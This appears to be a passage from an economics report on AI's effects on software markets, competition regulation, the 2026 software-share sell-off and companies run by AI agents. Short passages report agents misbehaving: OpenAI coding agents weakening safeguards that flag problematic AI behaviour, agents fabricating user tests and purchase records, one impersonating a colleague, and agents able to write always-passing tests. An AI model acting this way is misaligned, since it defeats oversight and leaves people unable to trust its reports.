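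Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* that regulators should therefore look at dependencies across chips, cloud services, models and distribution together, since many competing products can depend on the same few suppliers. This shared dependence is the layered outcome described at the start.

An AI model's supplier could also compete with its customers. It can see which of their products are growing, and with AI agents it could build its own version in weeks. The DMA addresses this problem by banning gatekeepers from using business customers' non-public data to compete with them, and the Commission says the ban may apply to gatekeepers' AI services. But a company that supplies only a model can't be a gatekeeper unless the model counts as one of the ten services the DMA lists. The closest is cloud computing, because customers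 use the model on the supplier's servers, but the Commission has not decided whether a model qualifies. Adding a new category would require legislation.

Regulators could count everyone who uses products built on the model. In the example, that would give 200 million users, well above the threshold. But a supplier can reach many users without having much power over the software firms that build on its model. If those firms can switch to another model in an afternoon, the supplier cannot exploit them for long, and the low concentration that Akimitsu found in model use suggests that many have alternatives. A sensible threshold would combine reach with evidence of switching costs, though that evidence takes longer to establish than a user count.

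### Britain's alternative, and the choice between rules and cases

Britain's digital markets law, in force since January 2025, relies more on the regulator's judgement than the Digital Markets Act does. The Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" if it has entrenched market power and a strategically significant position in a digital activity. The company must have a global turnover above £25 billion or a British turnover above £1 billion, but the law sets no minimum number of users and has no fixed list of services. The authority then writes rules for that company, which can defend its conduct by proving that the benefits to users outweigh the harm. In October 2025 the authority gave this status to Google in search, and to Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

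This flexibility lets Britain reach products that the EU list omits. Some respondents to the Commission's review wanted the list to include office software such as Microsoft 365. The British authority could propose designating Microsoft's business software without a change in the law, and it could do the same for a supplier of AI models with large enough sales. The process is slow, because designation takes up to nine months and the authority must then consult on each rule. When the authority designated Google's search business, it included the AI summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant.

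Advance rules work best against conduct that is familiar and rarely benefits users. Stopping a developer from mentioning a lower price is an obvious example. Self-preferencing is a less clear case, because a map at the top of a page of search results can be useful even when Google owns it. Conduct involving AI is often too new to be on any list of banned practices, which is an argument for keeping competition law available alongside the DMA.

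AI agents strengthen the case for advance rules in one respect. If they let a gatekeeper launch a new product every month, authorities can't pursue a case as long as the one over Teams for each product. A ban on gatekeepers favouring their own services in search rankings covers every new product from launch.

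## The 2026 fall in software shares: what AI does to makers of business software

Regulators spent years trying to loosen large software companies' hold on their customers. In February 2026, many investors concluded that AI agents would loosen it without regulators' help, at least for companies that sell software to businesses. They sold shares in many of these companies, including Salesforce, whose software stores businesses' customer records, and ServiceNow, whose software handles businesses' internal requests. Traders called the fall in share prices the "SaaSpocalypse".

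### The February sell-off

On 30 January Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work, according to Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox*. Each plugin prepared the agent for one kind of work, such as sales, legal review or financial analysis, and anyone could copy and change them for free. The heavy selling came on 3 February, when Thomson Reuters lost 15.8% and the legal-services company LegalZoom 19.7%, Oninvest reported. According to ArcaMax, the selling spread from legal and data companies to most of the software sector, and then to investment firms with money in it. Easton, Ren and Reinicke reported in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services* that a group of American software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell 6%, its worst day since April 2025.

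Microsoft, AppLovin, Intuit, Salesforce and ServiceNow each lost at least $50 billion of market value early in the year, according to iTiger's *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks*. Yet Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, pointed out that neither Salesforce nor ServiceNow had missed its earnings targets or told investors that it was losing customers because of AI. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, quotes a note from JPMorgan's analysts, who thought share prices reflected a worst case that was unlikely to happen within three to six months, because customers had signed multi-year contracts and would find it expensive to switch.

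Published estimates of the loss differ widely because they count different shares over different periods:

| Loss | Shares counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February | Easton and colleagues |
| About $300 billion | Two indexes of software developers, financial data providers and stock exchanges | 3 February | Wall Street Journal estimate, in Oninvest |
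| Almost $1 trillion | Holdings of an iShares software fund | Seven days to early February | Ford and Reinicke |
| $1.6 trillion | Holdings of a State Street software fund | From the start of 2026 | iTiger |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | From their peak, within a 12-month fall | JPMorgan, in Edwards |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Edwards describes the $2 trillion as one week's loss, but JPMorgan measured it from the peak. A good part of the decline therefore came before the plugins.

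### Share prices and sales by December

The main index of large American software and services companies fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April. By 6 October it had recovered and was up 5% for the year (Jose, 2026, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*). Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. But the index covers a mix of companies, including the consultancy Accenture and several cybersecurity companies that had more than doubled in value as customers spent heavily on protection.

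Makers of ordinary business software did much worse. ServiceNow's shares fell 19% on 29 October after it reported slower growth in contracts, although its revenue had beaten estimates (Moadel 2026, *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*). By 20 November the shares were down 42.8% since January. Salesforce's shares were down about 30% for the year by 4 December (Lange 2026, *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year*).

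AI agents are only one explanation for the autumn falls. Salesforce shares fell 9.45% on 17 November, when the company had published no new results. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) mentions that a series of technology failures had made investors nervous, and that fund managers had sold software shares to make room for Anthropic's share offering. Silverman's *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack* (2026) adds reports of redundancies and a cyberattack involving data that customers kept in Salesforce.

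Sales have held up much better than share prices. In the quarter to 31 October, Salesforce's revenue rose 13% to $11.6 billion, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Informatica, which Salesforce had bought, contributed $470 million, without which revenue grew about 8%. Customers had committed to pay Salesforce another $65.3 billion under existing contracts, 10% more than a year earlier, according to a Chinese summary of its filing, 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026). Salesforce is growing more slowly than it used to, but these figures give no sign that its customers are leaving.

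### Fewer employees, fewer seats

Investors combined several arguments against software makers. Fortune (2026) reported that executives of Palantir, which sells AI software to businesses, had argued that AI was now so good at writing and managing business software that it could make many suppliers irrelevant. A supplier can also lose revenue because of how it charges, even if its program remains essential.

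Most business software has per-seat pricing, so the customer pays for each employee who uses it. Suppose a company has 1,000 customer-service staff and pays $100 a month for each, or $1.2 million a year. If AI agents take over enough work for 600 people to handle the rest, the bill falls to $720,000. The supplier could charge for the agents' work instead. If the agents handle two million requests a year, the supplier needs to charge 24 cents per request to recover the missing $480,000. But a competitor may offer an agent that handles the same requests for 10 cents, and the customer can use it without moving its records, so the supplier would face competition that it did not face when charging for seats.

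Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in 2025 that AI agents had let the company cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. A Salesforce customer that made the same cut would need about 4,000 fewer user licences.

Salesforce also sells its own agents, called Agentforce, which brought in more than $1.5 billion a year by the summer of 2026, about 3% of the company's expected revenue. In December the company stopped publishing Agentforce's revenue and reported only that its agents had completed 7.2 billion tasks that quarter, up from 4 billion the quarter before, according to Faisal (2026), in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. A count of tasks can't show whether usage fees will replace seat fees, since the price per task may be falling.

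Lost seats also take time to show up in revenue. If customers on three-year contracts each cut their seats by 30% at renewal, the supplier loses only about 10% of its revenue in the first year. ServiceNow's slower contract growth is therefore more worrying than Salesforce's sales are reassuring. The threat to per-seat pricing is the most convincing part of the investors' case, although company accounts don't yet confirm it.

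### Customers that build their own tools

Investors also feared that companies would use AI to write their own software and cancel their subscriptions. The usual example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce and would soon drop Workday, which makes personnel software. Many people took this to mean that AI had replaced both.

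Siemiatkowski corrected that in a post on X in March 2025, writing that Klarna had *not* replaced its suppliers with a language model. It had collected data scattered across many programs into its own system, built on a database from another software company, Neo4j. Its staff used AI coding tools to build parts of that system faster. For personnel records, Klarna reportedly moved to Deel, a competitor of Workday. The best-known case of a customer replacing its supplier is therefore real, but AI had a supporting role in it. Siemiatkowski doubted that many companies would follow. He thought it more likely that a smaller number of software suppliers would take over the market and offer what Klarna had built to everyone else.

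His doubt probably comes from the cost of upkeep. Payroll software has to change whenever tax rules do, and somebody has to fix its security flaws. Suppose this takes $5 million of labour a year. A supplier with 5,000 customers spends $1,000 on each. If AI agents cut the cost by 95%, a customer with its own program still pays $250,000 a year, while the supplier's cost falls to $50 per customer. Only a customer whose subscription costs more than $250,000 a year has a reason to leave.

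Large customers do pay that much, and they can benefit without leaving their supplier. A bank that could credibly build its own system can ask for a discount, which lowers the supplier's revenue even though it hasn't lost a customer. Small businesses can't credibly threaten to build their own. Cheaper software labour may therefore reduce what big companies pay for business software without reducing what small ones pay.

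Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Jose that the disruption had not come nearly as fast as some on Wall Street expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test to come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres may make AI coding a larger threat.

### Rivals that copy the program

Copying has advanced further than in-house replacement. In October 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that people had used AI to write mostly functional copies of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs. Hobbyists were also rebuilding the source code of commercial video games, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that AI agents are good at this because they can automatically compare their version with the original and keep correcting the differences. A company inventing a new product has no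 original to compare it with. Copying should therefore get cheaper faster than invention does, which would reduce the reward for inventing.

The law gives software makers only partial protection against imitation. Copyright covers a program's text and artwork, but generally not what the program does. A developer who writes new code that behaves like Excel is in a much stronger legal position than one whose AI agent worked from Excel's own code. Courts have not yet decided many of the cases in between.

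OpenOffice has offered a free alternative to Microsoft Office's word processor and spreadsheet since 2002, and Microsoft still dominates the market. A more faithful copy written by AI might do better, because OpenOffice was never an exact copy and documents often lost their layout when people moved them between the two. But price alone has not won over most businesses in more than twenty years, so something other than the cost of writing the program must be protecting Microsoft.

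| Defence | Why a copy doesn't remove it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | The copy starts empty | A right to export data, and agents that convert it |
| Regulatory approval | Authorities approve a particular product, and a copy needs its own approval | Faster approval procedures |
| Connections to other systems | Owners of the other systems must allow access | Agents that write connections, and interoperability duties |
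| Trust | A new firm has no record of keeping data safe and may be unable to pay for a failure | Time, insurance and independent audits |
| Distribution | Customers already get the original in a suite or through a salesperson they know | Unbundling, as with Teams |

Customer records are probably Salesforce's best defence. About 80% of the 500 largest American companies keep customer lists, transactions and contract details with Salesforce, according to the Taiwanese market report *市場憂慮 AI 代理人衝擊軟體業 Salesforce 股價挫跌或遭低估 16%* (林, 2026). Another company's AI agent would need those records to do anything for a customer. ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, argues that AI depends on business software rather than replacing it, as AktienCheck reported. Both companies have an interest in that view, but it's hard to see how an agent could renew a contract without access to its terms.

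Some of these defences work partly because switching suppliers takes so much labour. Converting ten years of records or connecting two systems used to take consultants months, and agents can do much of that work if they have access. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* describes one established supplier using AI to pursue another's customers, which suggests that the first companies to benefit from lower switching costs may be other large suppliers.

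The supplier can also refuse access. In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging program, Slack, so that other companies could no longer copy messages in bulk or store them for long. This restricted AI companies such as Glean, which search documents and messages for their customers. As code gets cheaper to produce, access to data becomes a larger part of what keeps competitors out, so rules on moving data and on interoperability, like those in the Teams commitments, matter more.

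### How many firms survive when entry gets cheaper

Suppose AI does make it much cheaper to enter a software market. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, analyses how entry costs affect a market. In its simplest model, identical firms each pay a one-off cost F to enter. Customers spend a total of S, so each of N firms receives S/N in revenue. Prices fall as more firms enter, so each firm keeps only 1/N of its revenue after running costs. Its profit before the cost of entry is therefore S/N × 1/N, or S/N².

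New firms enter as long as this profit covers F, so entry stops when S/N² = F, which gives N = √(S/F). If revenue over the life of the products (S) is $100 million and the entry cost (F) is $4 million, the market supports √(100/4) = 5 firms. If AI cuts the entry cost to $0.25 million, the market supports √(100/0.25) = 20 firms.

| | Entry cost of $4 million | Entry cost of $0.25 million |
|---|---|---|
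| Surviving firms | 5 | 20 |
| Revenue per firm | $20 million | $5 million |
| Share kept after running costs | 20% | 5% |
| Profit before entry cost | $4 million | $0.25 million |
| Price per $1 of running cost | $1.25 | $1.05 |
| Concentration index (HHI) | 2,000 | 500 |

These numbers illustrate the dispersal hypothesis. When entry costs fall to a sixteenth of their original level, the number of firms only quadruples, because each new firm takes customers from the others and pushes down the price. The concentration index drops from above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market to far below it, and customers pay about 16% less.

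The result depends on how hard the firms compete on price. If two sell exact copies and keep undercutting each other, the price falls to the running cost and neither recovers even $0.25 million. A firm that expects this will stay out, which can leave a single seller. Exact copying could therefore produce fewer firms than imperfect copying.

### When firms spend the savings on competing

In the simple model, F is a fixed fee for entering. But in many markets firms choose how much to spend, and a firm that spends more on quality or advertising wins customers from the rest. Sutton showed that in such markets cheaper entry may not change the number of firms.

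Let β be the percentage by which a firm's cost rises when it makes its product 1% better. In a standard version of Sutton's model, the number of firms, N, satisfies N + 1/N = 2 + β/2. Neither S nor F appears in the equation. If β is 6.4, five firms survive, since 5 + 0.2 = 2 + 3.2. In a market worth $100 million, each firm spends $4 million, as before.

Suppose AI cuts the cost of every level of quality to a sixteenth of what it was. A firm could then make its old product for $0.25 million. But its competitors can still afford to spend $4 million, and in this example a product 25% worse than the other four sells nothing. So all five firms keep spending $4 million. Their products become about 54% better, which is good for customers, but a newcomer with $0.25 million still can't enter.

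Business software has features of both models. Once a simple invoicing tool is good enough, more spending wins few customers, so many small firms could survive in that market. Buyers of a system that runs a bank's customer service compare security, features and support, and suppliers pay large sales teams to reach them. Salesforce spent about $13 billion on sales and marketing and $5.5 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025, according to its annual report. AI agents may write code for almost nothing, but they can't increase the time a bank's managers are willing to give to sales pitches. If every supplier uses agents to send more pitches, each may have to spend more to get noticed.

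Bessen's finding that large firms gained most from their own software also fits the escalation model better than the simple one. Programming became much more productive over the decades he studied, and the leading firms responded by building larger systems.

### Many software makers, or richer suppliers

One interpretation of the 2026 fall in software shares is that business software is becoming an ordinary competitive industry. More firms will make it, margins will shrink and customers will pay less. If so, the investors who sold Salesforce shares were right to expect lower profits, and regulators have little to worry about. Experiments with companies run almost entirely by AI agents test how cheaply new firms can enter the market.

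The other reading is that the profit moves to the companies that supply models and computing power. Both could happen together, as Sutton's numbers illustrate. Running costs take $80 million of the $100 million in revenue with five firms, and $95 million with 20. For an AI product, much of that cost is inference, which the software maker buys from a model or cloud supplier. If the supplier raises its price, all 20 firms pass the increase on to customers because they have almost no margin to absorb it. The customers' 16% saving could then go to the supplier.

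Share prices in 2026 fit the second reading somewhat better. By early October an index of semiconductor companies had risen 87.5% for the year, against 5% for software, according to Jose. As the consolidation hypothesis predicts, Anthropic, whose plugins set off the February selling, supplies models to software makers and also sells products that compete with theirs. *Anthropic’s Secret Weapon Is Its Manic Productivity* (Olson, 2026) reported that the company had roughly 2,000 employees and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone.

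Investors were marking down cloud companies because their spending on AI might not pay off, and software companies because AI would destroy them. Both fears could be right if several model suppliers compete until inference sells for little more than it costs. AI could then ruin software makers' margins and still fail to repay the investment in data centres, with customers getting the benefit. Dubach, crediting Vivek Arya of Bank of America, argues that the two fears contradict each other. Whether they do depends on how much competition model suppliers face, which the French competition authority has begun to examine.

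Salesforce, the best-known target of the sell-off, has not yet lost the profit that investors expect its customers or AI suppliers to take. Its operating margin rose over the year from 21.3% to 22.8%.

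## Companies run with AI agents and almost no staff

Besides writing a program, a software company has to fix faults, keep the servers running, defend them against attackers, answer and bill customers, find new ones and meet its legal duties. If AI agents can do only part of this, a newcomer still has to hire people for the rest, so the cost of entering the market falls less than the cost of writing code.

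### Building, repairing and running the program

Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which tracks what agents do for its own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished a task with no human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
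| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | 25%, August to mid-October |

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the rise since March is not a reliable measure of how much the agents improved. The figures understate the improvement if researchers began handing over harder work, and overstate it if they got better at picking suitable tasks.

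Monitoring a training run is a lot like monitoring a company's servers, since in both cases the agent reads measurements and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The code that serves models is closer to the systems that keep an online product running, and agents working on that code needed help three times out of four. OpenAI's systems serve about a billion people, so a small firm that rents its servers from Amazon has an easier job. Still, if a new version of a product takes five independent tasks of two to four hours each, agents with a 46% success rate per task would finish all five unaided about 2% of the time.

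Maintaining software usually costs more than building it. *SWE-CI* (2026), a test of how well agents maintain a program through many changes, cites estimates that maintenance makes up 60 to 80% of software's lifetime cost. At 70%, agents that wrote the first version for free but couldn't maintain it would save the owner only 30%. In this test, the leading models of early 2026 struggled to keep the code in good condition.

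In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python programs. The agents attempted each later change twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from code they had produced themselves. They succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. The gap grew to 14 points when the tests from all the earlier changes also had to pass.

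In one sequence of tasks, an agent wrote faulty code for splitting a program's input into lines. It reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed, but it solved that task when it started from the developers' version. Two-thirds of the programs that agents had already changed failed at least one earlier test before the next task began. Agents got everything working in only 1.9% of the tasks that started from one of these failing programs. When the agents' earlier code passed all its tests, they did no worse than when they started from the developers' version.

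So the agents broke something, couldn't tell because they couldn't see the tests, and built on top of it. The code they wrote was not especially hard to work on. Most of the programs were small, and one of the two models was the low-cost DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models probably make fewer such mistakes, though a large commercial program has more places to make them. The result also suggests that established companies have an advantage over newcomers that copy their programs, because the newcomers don't get the years of tests or the thousands of customers who report faults.

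Agents were already useful for security in 2025. In the final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 61%. Models have improved a lot since, but attackers can use them too, and an intruder needs only one flaw that the defender missed. A company's own agents can also create security problems. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

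Agents have most visibly taken over customer support, as the job cuts at Salesforce show, and other office work is following. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of OpenAI's agent Codex, which started as a programming tool. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who are not software developers. In June 2026, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI produced 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, but the amount of text doesn't measure how much useful work they did. OpenAI employed or paid all of the paper's authors.

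### Code that no human reads

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling who can use a company's computer systems, has gone further than most companies in taking people out of programming. One of its teams, which has three people, forbids humans to write or review code. Willison (2026) visited the team and, in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, described how it checks what its AI agents produce.

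An agent that writes both a program and its tests can cheat by writing a test that always passes. StrongDM's team therefore writes descriptions of what a user should be able to do, called scenarios, and often keeps them outside the code, where the agents can't see them. A language model judges what share of the trial runs would probably have satisfied the user. StrongDM's product connects to services like Slack and Google Drive, so the agents also built working imitations of those services. Simulated users can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the imitations without hitting the real services' usage limits.

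Hidden scenarios are a sensible answer to the problem that Pan and colleagues found, because the team can rerun the old scenarios after every change. They are a weaker defence against attackers, who look for behaviour that nobody thought to describe, and this matters for a company that sells security software.

The team recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units AI suppliers bill by. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month, or $240,000 a year, which is about what an engineer earned in the $50 million example at the start. Each engineer then costs twice as much and has to produce more than twice as much to be worth it. Willison points out that a competitor could copy a new feature with a few hours of agent work, which leaves less time to earn the money back. Individual developers can spend far less, and Willison's own plan costs $200 a month.

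### Companies made of agents

StrongDM's agents work for an existing company with human managers. Other experiments have had agents run the whole business, and the first ones went badly. In 2024 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm with a chat system, file store and simulated colleagues, and gave agents 175 office and programming tasks. The best model completed 24% of them, and a newer one later completed 30%. When one agent couldn't find the colleague it needed to ask, it gave another user that colleague's name.

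In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up whose other founders and staff were all AI agents. The agent acting as chief technology officer reported user tests that had never taken place. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages planning it. They did produce a working web app after about three months, with a human programmer's help. The experiment used models that are now long out of date, so its results are weak evidence of what agents can do in 2026.

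A more recent company, Zero Human Corp, has eleven AI agents and one human board member, who sets its direction but does none of the work. It published its 30-day results in *$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live*. The agents completed 1,507 tasks and launched seven products in eight days. On average, each task cost about $3.30 in computing, which is very cheap labour, but brought in only 14 cents of revenue.

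The company concluded that its difficulty was distribution, since it could build products much faster than it could find buyers. To attract visitors from search engines, its agents had published more than 90 articles and over 6,700 automatically generated web pages, and it expected this to work after about six months. That may be optimistic, because other people's agents can publish just as many pages, and space on the first page of Google's results is limited.

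One of the products was a $199 kit for starting a similar company, made from the company's own files. A single sale would nearly equal the first month's revenue of $207. The experiment also served as advertising for the company, which won't work as well for the hundredth company of this kind. Many start-ups with human founders earn nothing in their first month, so the low revenue doesn't prove that the idea has failed.

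The agents also couldn't take payments, send email from the company's addresses or use its social media accounts until the board member had unlocked each service. Better models won't entirely remove that obstacle, because banks and payment companies are legally required to know who their customers are, and they want a person or a registered company they can hold responsible.

### A shop and a café

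Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to shops. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude, and told it to open a store. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

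Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate report that $60,000 was left by September and that the store's revenue was far below what the model cost to run. The location was good for passing trade, but the reporter found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. It sold board games, soap dispensers and an odd selection of paperbacks. Early on, one of Andon's founders had said that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks separately but might lack a "strategic element", according to *When an AI agent opens a new store*.

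The café, in Stockholm, opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Lichtenberg. But within about a month Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, partly on one-off opening costs, and had taken only $5,700 in sales. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the model often cost at least as much as the day's takings.

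Mona bought 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Andon said the excess stock built up because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Mona lost track of what it had already ordered. Luna also forgot things. It dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

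Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June that the businesses ran without human decision-makers. Later reports from the store cast doubt on that. The SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to approve Luna's decisions, and a clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that "it's almost like I'm running the store". Petersson was more candid about the agents' trouble with scale. An Andon agent that took orders from about 25 journalists lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the deadline.

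Forgetting orders is a technical fault that a better memory system could fix. The lack of customers is harder to diagnose, because many cafés with human managers also fail in their first year and Andon didn't open a second café under a human manager for comparison. In September, Andon began offering Pion, its software for running companies, to outsiders through a waiting list, so there should eventually be more than two cases to judge by.

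### Base44 and Medvi

Two businesses that people built largely with AI tools found customers. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, launched one of them, Base44, in early 2025, alone and without outside investors. Users describe an app in ordinary language and Base44 builds it. Wix, which sells tools for making websites, bought the company that June for about $80 million, with further payments if it did well. At the time, Base44 was about six months old and had eight employees and about 250,000 users.

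Shlomo sold to Wix partly because he didn't think Base44 could reach the necessary scale by itself. Wix already had more than 250 million registered users and a large marketing budget. By November, Wix expected Base44's annualized revenue to reach at least $50 million by the end of 2025. Base44 shows that one person can build a product that hundreds of thousands of people want. But like Instagram, it was bought by an established company with more customers.

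Medvi looks like stronger evidence for tiny companies, because it stayed independent. It sells weight-loss drugs and other medicines online. *The New York Times* profiled it in April 2026 and compared it with a larger competitor, Hims & Hers:

| 2025 | Medvi | Hims & Hers |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $401 million | about $2.4 billion |
| Employees | 2 | about 2,400 |
| Sales per employee | about $200 million | about $1 million |

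Medvi gave the *Times* access to its accounts to verify its revenue and profit, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, built the company using ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools, and his brother is the only other employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted a one-person business worth $1 billion. He told the *Times* he would like to meet Gallagher, Moneywise reports.

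The comparison of employees is misleading, though, because two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. AI may have replaced a marketing department and some programmers, but it did not replace the doctors. If the outsourced work took as many people per dollar of sales as it does at Hims & Hers, Medvi's $401 million in sales required about 400 people, nearly all of them on other companies' payrolls. Medvi reported a profit of about 16% of sales, so its costs were about $335 million. Since it had only two employees, most of that must have gone to other businesses.

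Medvi also started with a product that millions of people were already looking for, but how it reached them is in dispute. Moneywise lists allegations of deepfake images and misleading advertisements, as well as a class action lawsuit. On 20 February 2026, six weeks before the *Times* profile, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent Medvi a warning letter for misbranding the drugs it sold, a violation that includes making false or misleading claims about a medicine. A warning letter asks a company to correct a violation and is not a court judgment, and the allegations remain unproven. But the FDA wrote to Medvi and not only to its contractors, so a company that outsources its compliance work can still be answerable for the claims on its website.

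### Why firms stop growing

*The Nature of the Firm* (Ronald Coase, 1937) offers a theory that fits Medvi's arrangement. A company does work itself when managing the work costs less than buying it, and the cost of buying includes finding a supplier, agreeing a price and enforcing the contract, as well as the price itself. If a company can run its own payroll for $50,000 a year, and an outside service charges $45,000 but takes $10,000 of staff time to choose and supervise, the company will keep payroll in-house. If agents cut that $10,000 to $1,000, the company will buy the service instead.

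Agents also make it cheaper to run payroll in-house, so they could make firms larger or smaller. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could shrink firms if it mainly made buying from other companies easier, or enlarge them if it mainly made managing easier. CareValidate and OpenLoop sold their services in a form that a two-person company could use, which suggests that buying has become easy in at least one industry.

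In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that each layer of management in a large firm loses some of what those at the top intended, because managers misunderstand instructions, pass on incomplete reports or pursue their own aims. In a simplified version of his model, every manager supervises ten people and everyone earns $100,000 a year. A worker who did exactly what the owner wanted would produce $160,000 of value, but each layer of management loses 10% of it in one case and 5% in another.

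| Layers of managers | Workers | Yearly profit if each layer loses 10% | Yearly profit if each layer loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $0.3 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 | 100 | $1.9 million | $3.3 million |
| 3 | 1,000 | $5.5 million | $26 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | Loss of $61 million | $192 million |

With a 10% loss per layer, the firm does best with 1,000 workers and would lose money with 10,000. With a 5% loss, profit keeps rising until the firm has six layers and a million workers, provided it can find enough customers. Cutting the loss from 10% to 5% raises the small firm's profit by about a quarter, but raises that of the firm with 1,000 workers almost fivefold. Agents that carried out instructions more faithfully than human managers would therefore help large firms far more than newcomers, which is the best theoretical argument for the consolidation hypothesis.

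Agents may not carry out instructions more faithfully than employees do, even though they have no careers to protect and a company can give a thousand copies the same instruction word for word. HurumoAI's technology chief invented its results, and Andon's ordering agent recorded purchases that it hadn't made. These are false reports of the kind Williamson worried about. Copies of one model may also all overlook the same problem, whereas a thousand employees would make different mistakes and some would notice the others'. Lichtenberg quotes Petersson as saying that an agent does a single task very well but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once. If that stays true, large firms will find agents harder to manage than small firms do. But it may change soon, since the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finished unaided doubled in seven months.

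### Giants or newcomers

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs modelled firms in which workers do routine tasks and pass difficult problems to specialists. In the model, AI that can only do routine work moves people into problem solving and makes firms smaller, while AI that can solve the difficult problems moves people into routine work and makes firms larger. If the model is right, an early wave of tiny companies would be a poor guide to the size of firms once agents improve.

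The best data on actual firms predate AI agents. Tania Babina and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), followed American companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that those investing more in AI grew faster. The gains went mainly to firms that were already large. However, they measured investment by counting employees with AI skills, who were scarce and expensive at the time. A newcomer in 2026 can rent an agent without hiring such employees, so large firms' advantage may have shrunk.

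The number of small founders may be growing. Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups, found that the proportion of new American start-ups with a single founder rose from about 24% in 2019 to 36% in the first half of 2025. The increase began before agents could do much, and a start-up with one founder may go on to hire hundreds of people. The figures also don't show how many of these start-ups survive, which is the stricter test of the dispersal hypothesis.

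Newcomers may also pay more for the same work. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and those in the top tenth used at least $23,000, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year. OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models, while a start-up would pay close to the list price for the same help. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. If agents are worth that much to a team, a company that can get them cheaply has a strong reason to expand without hiring.

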